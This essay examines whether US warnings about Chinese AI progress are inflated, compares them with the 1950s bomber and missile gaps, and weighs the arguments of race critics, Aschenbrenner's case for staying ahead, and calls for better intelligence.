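# Threat inflation and "gap" narratives in warnings about rival AI progress

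## What a warning about a rival's AI claims, and when it is inflated

For years American officials, congressional commissions, think tanks and technology companies have warned that China is close behind the United States in artificial intelligence (AI), or racing to get ahead. Critics say many of these warnings exaggerate the danger, a practice political scientists call threat inflation. They compare the warnings to the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range bombers and then in missiles.

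Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, is among those who make the comparison. He set up and led two Defense Department organisations for fielding AI, Project Maven and the Joint AI Center. He is reported to have said, apparently in reply to a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article that Jenny Xiao co-wrote, that the United States is close to repeating the "bomber-missile gap" error with AI. Shanahan (2023), in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, told a Senate forum that December that exaggerated claims about AI, together with uncertainty about other countries' actual military capabilities, were fuelling "a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation". He firmly rejected the idea that the United States had lost the race, because China's military had much the same trouble as the Pentagon in using AI at scale. Yet he also wrote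 that the country must not slow down, and he asked for a substantial increase in AI funding. A year and a half later, he was still challenging the "AI arms race" narrative as a guest on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, according to a 2025 notice of the episode from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct senior fellow.

Shanahan thinks the claims are overblown but still wants the money. These positions are consistent because a warning about a rival contains several claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

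### Who warns, and on what authority

An estimate is a written intelligence judgment, made under uncertainty, about what a rival has, intends or will have. The most formal American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies in which any agency may record its dissent. A warning is a message to decision makers that a rival may soon gain a dangerous capability, sent early enough for them to act. The need to be early makes every warning weaker as evidence, because waiting for solid proof usually leaves too little time to act.

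Intelligence agencies issue both assessments and warnings. Their 2026 threat assessment describes Beijing's approach to AI as a coordinated national effort, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Congressional commissions and think tanks mostly issue warnings, usually with recommendations. Companies issue warnings too. In March 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes this line as an example of firms using national security to argue against regulation.

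OpenAI's sentence looks a little like an intelligence judgment because it names a rival, an aim and a date. But it comes from the company's reply to a government request for advice on AI policy, and the company had a stake in that policy. An AI company knows a great deal about how models work and how fast they improve, probably more than most intelligence analysts do, but it doesn't learn from that work what China's leaders have decided. In such submissions, companies also don't have to state how confident they are or include colleagues' dissenting views. The claim may still be right, but it needs support from another source.

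Official warnings can also be inflated. Politicisation means bending an estimate, or its public use, to suit a policy or an interest. The public use matters as much as the estimate itself. The Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* draws on the scholarly literature to argue that decision makers can inflate a military threat even when the agencies under them have assessed it reasonably well. For example, a speech based on a careful estimate can leave out the doubts stated in it.

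### Capability, intent and consequence

The Quincy Institute holds that a military threat depends on both the capacity and the willingness to do harm. Some analysts argue that only capacity counts, because intentions are unknowable and can change overnight. The institute responds that the major industrial democracies did not arm against one another after the Second World War, although several had the means to be dangerous, so counting weapons would not have predicted how they behaved.

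A warning about a rival's AI makes a claim about capability (what the rival has), a claim about intent (what it is trying to do) and a further claim about consequence (what follows if it succeeds). AI warnings need this third claim because people who have thought hard about the question disagree about what a much better AI system would do for the state that owned it, whereas everyone knows roughly what a missile does.

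An invented case shows how each claim can go wrong on its own. Suppose a commission is reporting on a rival country, Ostrand. Its staff know that Ostrand's best model matches the home country's best on one public programming test and trails by about eight months on every other test. They also know that Ostrand's national plan puts nearly all its money into AI for factories and hospitals, and has one line about reaching human-level AI some day. The analysts they consult expect that if Ostrand did get ahead, it would have an advantage in cyber operations for perhaps a year.

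The commission could inflate the capability by reporting only the programming test and announcing that Ostrand has caught up, even if everything else it said about the plan and the cyber advantage was accurate. Or it could report the eight-month gap accurately but describe a plan to fit out factories as an order to reach human-level AI, whatever it takes. Or it could get both of those right but claim that whoever leads will dominate the world permanently, when its own analysts had spoken of a year-long cyber advantage. A fact-checker who looked only at the test scores would miss the last two errors.

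Small exaggerations also multiply. Suppose the chance is one in two that Ostrand can reach the capability, one in two that it will try if it can, and one in two that grave harm follows if it does both. The chance of all three is then one in eight, or 12.5 per cent. A speaker who puts each chance at four in five has not exaggerated any of them very much, but has raised the total to 51 per cent.

Claims about capability tend to reach the public as gap narratives, which are public claims that a rival is ahead, or about to draw level, in one measurable thing, used to call for a faster effort at home. Christopher Mouton, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much work for the US military, collected modern examples in RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023). He found worries about a hypersonic missile gap, a microelectronics gap, an artificial intelligence gap,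 a "subversion gap", a "cobalt gap" and an "agility gap". His title comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a proposal that people survive a nuclear war in mine shafts leads straight to the fear that the Soviets have better mine shafts. Mouton objects to treating any shortfall as a threat to national survival without first asking which shortfalls matter, though he does not think the modern gaps are laughable.

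Measuring a gap also requires assessing both sides. That is why Shanahan asked the intelligence agencies for "net assessments", which compare the two, and wanted them to cover how each military organises itself to use AI as well as the technology and the funding. According to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), even a full picture of where either military stands is difficult to assemble, and existing assessments often leave out what Chinese experts themselves say about their difficulties. Secrecy makes the comparison harder. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not released, so the true gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". People tend to hear only "smaller", but hidden models make the size of the gap more uncertain and are not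 by themselves evidence that it is smaller.

**Intent.** There is less evidence about a rival's intent, so analysts tend to fall back on mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival sees its situation and will act as they would in its place. An American analyst might assume, for example, that Beijing wants from AI what Washington wants. Mirror imaging can understate a threat as easily as inflate it, since a cautious government may assume that its rival is cautious too.

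The largest claims are about the consequences of falling behind, and most of them depend on two ideas. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, along with superintelligence, which is AI far beyond that level. The second is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could achieve lasting dominance over all rivals. People combine these ideas to argue that the first country to build AGI wins everything, and that a lag of a few months could determine which country dominates this century.

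The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes two assumptions in this argument, that the race has a finish line and that the leader can hold its lead by denying rivals computing power. It argues that there is no finish line because no single threshold in AI development confers omnipotence and competitors will copy whatever the leader builds. The Asia Society adds that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. That analogy is weaker than it looks, because atomic bombs did not help to design better bombs, whereas those who believe in a decisive advantage expect AI to speed up AI research, so that a short lead could grow into a long one. Counting Chinese models cannot settle whether it would, because that is an open question about the technology.

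Other consequence claims are more modest and easier to test. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) starts from the premise that deterrence depends on each side's weapons being able to survive a first strike. The specific question is then whether better AI would let one side find and destroy the other's weapons. The Cipher Brief reports an opposing view, that a lead of months means little in war because armed forces take years to absorb the technology.

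The same capability claim can also be used to support opposite conclusions. Abiri accepts that the gap between American and Chinese systems has narrowed quickly. He concludes that the United States should keep its safety rules, since a lead that disappears in months is not worth giving them up for. A company that wants lighter rules could cite the same narrowing as proof that the matter is urgent.

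### When concern becomes inflation

The standard definition of threat inflation comes from *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009), a book of essays that followed the Iraq war. Its editors, Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, call it an attempt by elites to create concern that goes "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Urgency matters because a speaker can describe a danger accurately and still inflate it by claiming it will arrive ten years sooner than the evidence suggests.

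Many scholars, including several of the book's contributors, find the definition imperfect. One difficulty is that the word "attempt" seems to require a motive. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* also implies a motive, since it treats threat inflation as a kind of theatre put on to win support for a policy. But motives are hard to prove, and a sincere official can frighten people just as badly as a cynical one. A more useful definition leaves motive out and says that threat inflation is raising more concern about a threat than a disinterested reading of the evidence available at the time would justify. This definition covers sincere exaggeration and excludes accurate warnings from lobbyists who profit from them.

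A harder problem is that no reader is disinterested. In a 2004 *International Security* article on how the Iraq war was sold, Chaim Kaufmann offered signs of inflation that an outsider can look for instead. The first is a claim outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible. The second is a pattern of worst-case claims on largely unrelated questions, since honest errors should fall in both directions. He also looked for double standards, where alarming reports are accepted more easily than reassuring ones, and for circular reasoning, such as the argument that Saddam Hussein's hostility showed he had forbidden weapons and that the weapons showed his hostility. A circular argument about AI would infer a secret Chinese AGI programme from China's ambition, then cite the programme as evidence of that ambition.

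A warning can use frightening language without being inflated, because some things are frightening, so such language is not on the list. In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Rosenberg (2025) describes persuasion through fear as a long tradition in both American parties, with rewards as well as risks. Her two cases are climate change and China.

The literature on threat inflation has its own slant. Cato and Quincy both favour a more restrained American foreign policy, and because the field developed around the case of Iraq, its researchers have naturally collected false alarms. Scholars of surprise attack, who start from Pearl Harbor, have instead collected cases in which real threats were missed.

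### Two ways of being wrong

A warning can meet a real threat or an absent one, and so can silence.

| | The threat is real | The threat is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Decision makers have time to prepare. They pay for the preparation, and the rival may react to it. | False alarm. Money and talent go to the wrong place, the rival may arm in response, and chances to cooperate pass. |
| **Silence** | Missed threat. The rival gains the capability before anyone has prepared, and late measures cost more or fail. | No cost, and nobody gets credit for the restraint. |

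The Quincy Institute argues that exaggerating the danger from China can harm the United States at least as much as underestimating it. Which error does more harm could depend on the threat.

The table sorts outcomes, which people learn later. Inflation is a fault in what someone said given what they knew at the time, so the outcome can be a poor guide to whether a warning was inflated. Let *p* be the chance, on the present evidence, that a threat is real. Let *M* be the extra harm from missing it and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Warning is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed threat would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 per cent. Warnings sent at exactly that threshold will turn out false nine times in ten, but all of them will have been justified, provided the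 sender gave the chance as 10 per cent. A sender who gave it as 60 per cent inflated the threat, even if it proved real. By the same threshold, an analyst who puts the chance at 30 per cent and keeps quiet has failed, whether or not anything happens.

Much of the disagreement over AI is about *M* and *F*. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage will set *M* so high that very slight evidence is enough. But *F* may also be enormous. Shanahan feared that both countries would rush out AI systems that were "untested, unproven, and potentially unsafe", and Abiri feared that they would race to deploy an AGI nobody could control. If both errors might be catastrophic, the conclusion depends on *p*.

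A warning can also change the threat it describes. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and lead it to respond in kind. A false alarm about a rival's programme can therefore lead the rival to start one, which makes the warning look correct in hindsight. A sound warning can lead to preparations that deter the rival, and it is then remembered as a scare because the threat never materialised. Judging either warning fairly requires checking documents from the time for what the agencies had collected, how sure they were, and which of their doubts reached the public.

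## Three views of American warnings about Chinese AI

People who argue about these warnings fall roughly into three camps. One thinks the warnings are inflated and could cause the race they describe. Another thinks the threat is real and that keeping quiet about it would be the worse mistake. The third cares more about finding out who is right than about taking a side now, so it wants better information about what rivals have and intend. Many people, including Shanahan, draw on more than one camp.

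### The case that the warnings are inflated

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk and governance, made this case in an essay called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take it further by setting out what a race would cost. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. China is not at present racing to build AGI or superintelligence. (Disputed.)
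2. American companies and officials say that it is, and their story shapes American policy.
3. A real race would be extremely dangerous for everyone, Americans included.
4. If the United States acts as though it is in a race, China may feel that it has to join in. (Disputed.)

It follows that the warnings cause more alarm than the evidence supports, and that they could eventually make themselves true.

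Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He doesn't deny that China competes with the United States in AI, only that it is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote him calling that story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does accept part of the reasoning behind it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which he grants that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. So a person can believe that AGI would be as powerful as the most worried people expect and still think that China isn't trying to get it first.

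In 2025 he expanded on his point about intent with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China. They argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that the government mainly wants AI to help the economy. They say American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the threat of Chinese AGI as an excuse.

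Rendall and colleagues focus mostly on Premise 3 and name three dangers. The simplest is that the United States could be overtaken, since at most one country can win a race. A country that is already ahead has the most to lose by starting a race.

A race could also lead to war. It would speed up the automation of weapons, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that is falling behind might be tempted to let machines decide when to launch its nuclear missiles. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could each conclude that they would win a fight. And a government that expects its rival to gain a permanent lead may prefer to fight before that happens.

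Rendall and colleagues are cautious about that last possibility. Superintelligence is still theoretical, politicians tend to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine anyone bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres over what looks like harmless research. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the United States and China might already fight over.

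They think the worst danger is that people lose control of the AI altogether. The underlying difficulty is what researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intended, and keep pursuing them when it is much cleverer than they are. It is quicker to build a powerful system without solving this problem, so a race gives an advantage to whoever takes less care. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on safety together. Rendall and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which describes a scenario where officials accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seems even worse to them.

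The debate is over premises 1 and 4; hardly anyone denies that a close race would be dangerous. Premise 4 is that American behaviour could draw China into a race, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rendall and colleagues present this as a possibility, and it fits the logic of the security dilemma. Opponents reply that Beijing can see for itself what AI does and will draw its conclusions whatever Americans say. If they are right, toning down the warnings would lose the United States time without preventing a race.

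Premise 2 has a smaller problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that Washington has allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd in the middle of an arms race. They take this as a sign that the American government hasn't consistently been racing. That seems fair, but it also suggests that the race story influences policy less than its critics fear.

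Rendall and colleagues would instead put safety first, working with China where possible and alone where not. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. Rendall and colleagues think solutions to the alignment problem are worth giving away for the same reason.

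### The case that the threat is real

The most developed version of the opposite case comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024 he published a long series of essays under the name Situational Awareness, one of which was *The Free World Must Prevail*. Its argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, and a lead of a year or two, perhaps even months, could be enough. (Disputed.)
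2. China is able to compete.
3. China's leaders will make an all-out effort once they understand what is at stake. (Disputed.)
4. A treaty would not hold, because the temptation to cheat would be too strong.
5. A comfortable lead would give the United States time to make AI safe, and a narrow one would not. (Disputed.)

Therefore the United States and its allies must stay well ahead, and people who can see the danger should say so now.

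Aschenbrenner warned about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He did not exaggerate what China already had, rating its best models as at most equal to those of America's second-tier companies. He also admitted that he did not know what the party intended. He expected it to recognize AGI's importance as AI began to automate software engineering and companies built trillion-dollar computing clusters, because he thought the same developments would alert the US government. He compared China to Google, which looked hopelessly behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

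Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could do the work of an enormous staff of brilliant scientists, without rest, and fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. A lead of one to three years would then give as great an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. He thinks a country with such a lead could even defeat a nuclear deterrent, for instance by finding submarines that nobody can find today.

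The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), disagrees about nuclear weapons. He argues that an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons at once, without being able to rehearse under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, vary its routines at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a country with superintelligence might be much richer and better armed than its rival and still not dare to invade it. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* questions premise 1 on different grounds, arguing that neither country is likely to keep a big enough lead for long enough.

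Aschenbrenner supported premise 2 with evidence about chips, electricity and theft. China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, which is older but good enough for training large models. In the previous decade, it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States had in total. American companies had better algorithms, but he thought their security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms, since someone could explain the key ideas in an hour's phone call. He thought China could also steal a finished model and skip the research.

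His argument against treaties depends on how quickly a country that cheated could get ahead. He says the arms control of the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so secretly building some more would not have changed much. With AI, a secret programme lasting a few months might give one side a decisive lead. Each government would know the other could do this, so neither could safely trust the agreement.

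Aschenbrenner says that the United States should assume China will race, even without knowing that it will, because wrongly assuming the opposite would do so much harm. That reasoning works only if a false alarm would do much less harm, and Rendall and colleagues think a false alarm could end in human extinction.

Versions of this view are common in American politics today. Rendall and colleagues cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress and called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Abiri quotes remarks from a Senate hearing in May 2025, where the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". According to Lawfare, Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated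 A.I.", meaning AI that the People's Republic of China controls.

In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *2028*, which says that America and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress people on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power between countries. Like Aschenbrenner, it stresses that time is short. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* responded by comparing the company's confidence to religious dogma and accusing it of being unwilling to consider opposing evidence.

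These people don't all mean the same thing by winning. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They also observed that the dominant view in Washington was still that America should keep a general technological lead over China, which is a much milder goal than getting to superintelligence first. Some senior people in the Trump administration don't believe AGI is close. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the idea "a distraction". To David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, winning meant that the world runs on American technology. Someone with that goal can talk about a race with China without accepting premise 1 or premise 5.

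### Whether a lead buys safety

Premise 5 turns the fear of losing control of AI into a reason to go faster. Aschenbrenner agrees that a tight race would be terrible for safety. If America were two months ahead, he says, it would have "no margin at all" and would rush ahead regardless. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical moment, or move a large share of its computing power from making AI stronger to making it safe. He calls this cashing in part of the lead. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI and common rules on safety.

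Rendall and colleagues have several objections to Aschenbrenner's argument. He fears that superintelligence would allow a dictatorship to last forever, but an American monopoly could help an American dictator too. His plan depends on China doing nothing while America builds the decisive weapon, and then giving in. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to improve safety. They say the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment.

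Aschenbrenner anticipates some of this in his essay. On dictatorship, he hopes that the temptation to abuse such power will meet "the wisdom of the Framers" of the American constitution, but this hope is not a mechanism for preventing abuse. He says more about China. He expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous", and the deal is partly meant to head off a last attempt at sabotage. Rendall and colleagues also weaken their own objection by giving good reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. But they think such a war becomes more likely if one side can see that the other's AI has started improving itself very fast, and the deal comes after that point.

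It is harder to say whether America would really use its lead to slow down. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, has said that for military AI "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Lawfare. Someone who believes that has no reason to slow down, however far ahead of China America is. A defender of Aschenbrenner could reply that a lead at least makes it possible to slow down, and that a later government might do so. This is true, but the lead would improve safety only if a government used it that way, and the chance of that has to be worth the extra danger of racing to get the lead.

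The premises are also in tension. If China can steal the key ideas in an hour, a two-year lead can disappear overnight. Aschenbrenner sees this, so he wants American companies to secure their research before anything else. And if Chinese companies are only months behind, according to AI Frontiers, the United States is already closer to his bad case than to his good one. A hawk will conclude that America must widen its lead quickly, but someone else could accept all of Aschenbrenner's reasoning, decide that a two-year lead is no longer possible, and reconsider the treaty he called fanciful.

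A lead is also useful only if officials know they have it. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and needs six months for safety work. It has time for that work, but officials who have been hearing that China is two months behind will think it doesn't, and they will rush as if the lead did not exist. So a person who accepts premise 5 ought to worry about inflated warnings at least as much as Ó hÉigeartaigh does.

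### The case for better intelligence

In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* argued that the United States has a habit of racing against nobody. It calls such episodes "mistaken sprints". Its case goes roughly as follows:

1. Governments have launched crash programmes to beat rivals that were not actually competing.
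2. These programmes did lasting harm, because they brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner.
3. AI invites the same mistake, since outsiders can't easily check what a rival's software can do.
4. Collecting more intelligence, and assessing it soberly, can catch the mistake in time. (Disputed.)

The Bulletin article's two examples are the missile gap and the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who pushed for the Manhattan Project did so because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, because his advisers thought that a bomb would take three or four years and the war needed the resources elsewhere. The Manhattan Project used 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944. The article argues that better intelligence could have freed that money for the rest of the war effort and delayed nuclear weapons, including the Soviet ones,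 which came sooner because Soviet spies stole secrets from the American project.

The article accepts that rivals can be dangerous and that some sprints are justified. It says the scientists were right to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Under the earlier definition, whether a warning is inflated depends on the evidence available at the time, so theirs was reasonable even though the programme they warned about turned out to be small. The first camp, by contrast, thinks Americans could already know better about China if they looked.

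On AI, the article relies on Missy Cummings, an expert in the field, who warns that progress is fairly easy to fake. A country could stage an impressive demonstration, and its rivals might spend fortunes trying to match something that never worked.

This is also the best reason to doubt premise 4. If AI is so easy to fake and so hard to observe, spies may not be able to settle the matter. In the German case, they would have needed to prove in the middle of a war that a secret programme was *not* under way. Analysts can photograph a missile field, but the things that matter most in AI, such as an improvement to a training method, may exist only on a company's private computers. Intelligence on AI would surely be better than guesswork, but it might well leave too much uncertainty to rule out either of the other camps' views.

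In her chapter of the 2025 collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that ignorance about rivals is the main danger, and that the way to reduce it is to develop AGI faster. She starts from the security dilemma, in which states that can't tell what capabilities a rival has, or whether they are for attack or defence, assume the worst. She blames this uncertainty for the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. AI could be worse because there is so little to count. She expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, and if progress stays hard to observe that long, governments will have many chances to misjudge each other.

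Faster progress would shorten this period, provided others could see it. Kreps wants visible signs of progress, such as published test results, the amount of computing power a developer uses and the electricity its data centres draw, but she doesn't ask anyone to publish their code. She also thinks AGI itself could ease tensions, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival would probably interpret a blockade or sanctions before they tried either.

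Kreps admits that a country that shows its AI progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that China might well prefer to hide its own. She hopes countries can move towards openness in small steps that each can check, since even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic misunderstanding.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger. He says competition is already making companies cut corners, and he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right about the date, the murky period that Kreps wants to shorten will be short anyway, and going faster would gain very little. The collection's editors think the disagreement depends partly on whether competition makes governments and companies less willing to be open. If it does, Kreps's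 remedy is hard to achieve, because racing would remove the transparency she wants along with speed.

Another difficulty, which applies to spying as much as to openness, is that clear information steadies relations only when it is reassuring. If it shows that a rival is about to pull away for good, it removes the doubt that was holding the other side back, and Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war is most likely in this situation. A government would still usually prefer to know, but the third camp is too optimistic if it assumes that the truth about a rival will always be calming.

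### Where the views part

All three camps appeal to the Cold War, and they take different lessons from it. The Bulletin article points to the missile gap as a case of Americans racing against a threat that wasn't there. Aschenbrenner points to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, which he thinks rested on American strength. Kreps remembers the crises. What the gaps of the 1950s really showed is a question about the past, and historians have the documents. Five more questions divide the camps over the present:

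1. How far do Chinese models trail American ones? A long lag would make warnings that China has caught up look inflated, but it would also give America the room that Aschenbrenner wants. A short one makes the warnings more accurate and his plan harder to carry out.
2. Is China trying to reach AGI first? Ó hÉigeartaigh says no, and Aschenbrenner in 2024 said not yet. Their real disagreement is about what would change Beijing's mind.
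3. Who uses the warnings, and for what? Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They think that some of the people spreading the race story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose.
4. Does believing that a rival is close make developers less careful? Rendall and colleagues and Aschenbrenner both think so. They would respond in opposite ways, by calming the race or by winning it early.
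5. Do the warnings make it harder to agree to slow AI down? Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks they are spoiling a real chance to cooperate with China. Aschenbrenner thinks that any such agreement would collapse anyway, so there is little to spoil.

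## What happened in the bomber gap and the missile gap

American intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet Union's long-range bombers in the mid-1950s and its long-range missiles from 1957 to 1961. In the mid-1960s they made the opposite mistake and failed to foresee most of a build-up of more than a thousand missiles. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has since declassified the main estimates, so researchers can compare the forecasts with what the Soviets actually had.

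### The bomber gap

American attachés in Moscow first saw the Bison, a four-engined jet bomber that looked able to reach the United States, in the spring of 1954. At the Aviation Day display on 13 July 1955, they counted ten flying past, then nine, then nine more. This account comes from a 1983 chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, which Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints alongside a once-secret history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter. Air Force intelligence officers reasoned that the Soviets must have about twice as many Bisons as they had flown, and raised their estimates.

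Many of the 28 Bisons may have been the same planes flying past more than once. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes ten Bisons, apparently all that existed, circling the reviewing stand in different formations so that they looked like at least twenty. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) describes ten bombers passing six times, which would make sixty. Kaplan treats the circling as a theory that analysts proposed years later and never confirmed. The trick is plausible, but nobody has a reliable count of the planes.

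The forecast of Soviet bomber numbers was based mostly on a factory, and the air show seemed to confirm it. The Soviets built every Bison at the Fili plant in Moscow. German airmen had photographed the plant during the war, and American analysts used the pictures to work out its floor space. They assumed that the plant ran two shifts, that output would rise along the same "learning curve" as at American aircraft makers, and that the Soviets would open a second plant once Fili reached its peak. On that basis, they forecast roughly 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s.

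American studies of targets had also suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to attack the United States effectively. Kaplan thinks this second calculation mattered most. Analysts were sure that Moscow wanted this capability, so they believed the evidence that fit their view and explained away the rest. Kaufmann found similar circular reasoning in the case for the Iraq war.

In March 1956 the agencies jointly credited the Soviets with about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a propeller-driven bomber of similar range. They forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by the middle of 1959. The estimate said that this forecast rested partly on the agencies' own judgment of what Soviet leaders would think they needed, and that the agencies could not say with confidence that these forces would exist. It also said that Moscow might decide to concentrate on missiles instead, which it did.

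Very little of this caution reached the public. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president, held three months of hearings on air power in 1956. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, testified that the Soviets would be stronger from 1958 on. He added that a stronger adversary "may feel that he should attack", according to Arms Control Wonk.

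A team of CIA economists under Edward Proctor found the mistake in the Air Force's estimate. The armed services were in charge of military intelligence, but Proctor's team estimated Soviet defence spending, which gave it a reason to ask for data on bombers. His analysts knew how to date Soviet goods from their serial numbers. They read the Bisons' tail numbers in the attachés' photographs of Fili and found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Air Force had assumed that the plant built bombers in batches of ten. The tail numbers pointed to batches of five, which halved the estimated output and made it seem that the second shift and second plant did not exist.

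By 1957 Proctor's team had no doubt that the official forecast was wrong. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small and that planes nobody had photographed might still exist. This was a fair objection at the time, and Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, hesitated to trust economists over airmen. But in 1956 the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, had begun crossing the Soviet Union. According to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the U-2's photographs and the CIA's work on aircraft factories had together deflated the gap by 1958. The Soviets never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers.

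The correction took around three years. Kaplan argues that even then, the Air Force could concede only because a more frightening threat had emerged.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviets announced that they had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which no defence could stop once it was in the air. On 4 October they put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. A month later a committee that President Eisenhower had set up under Rowan Gaither warned him in a secret report that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground.

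Between 1954 and March 1957, US intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik, they brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959, which Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction". In December 1957, they forecast that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

Kaplan, who gives slightly later dates, found no solid evidence for the figure of 500. He says Air Force Intelligence more or less replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. His account may be slightly too simple, since a new missile had flown across the Soviet Union, but no one could tell from a handful of test flights how many missiles the Soviets would build.

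Soviet leaders tried to encourage the mistake. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter record that by June CIA analysts were accepting this claim as fact.

#### Too few tests

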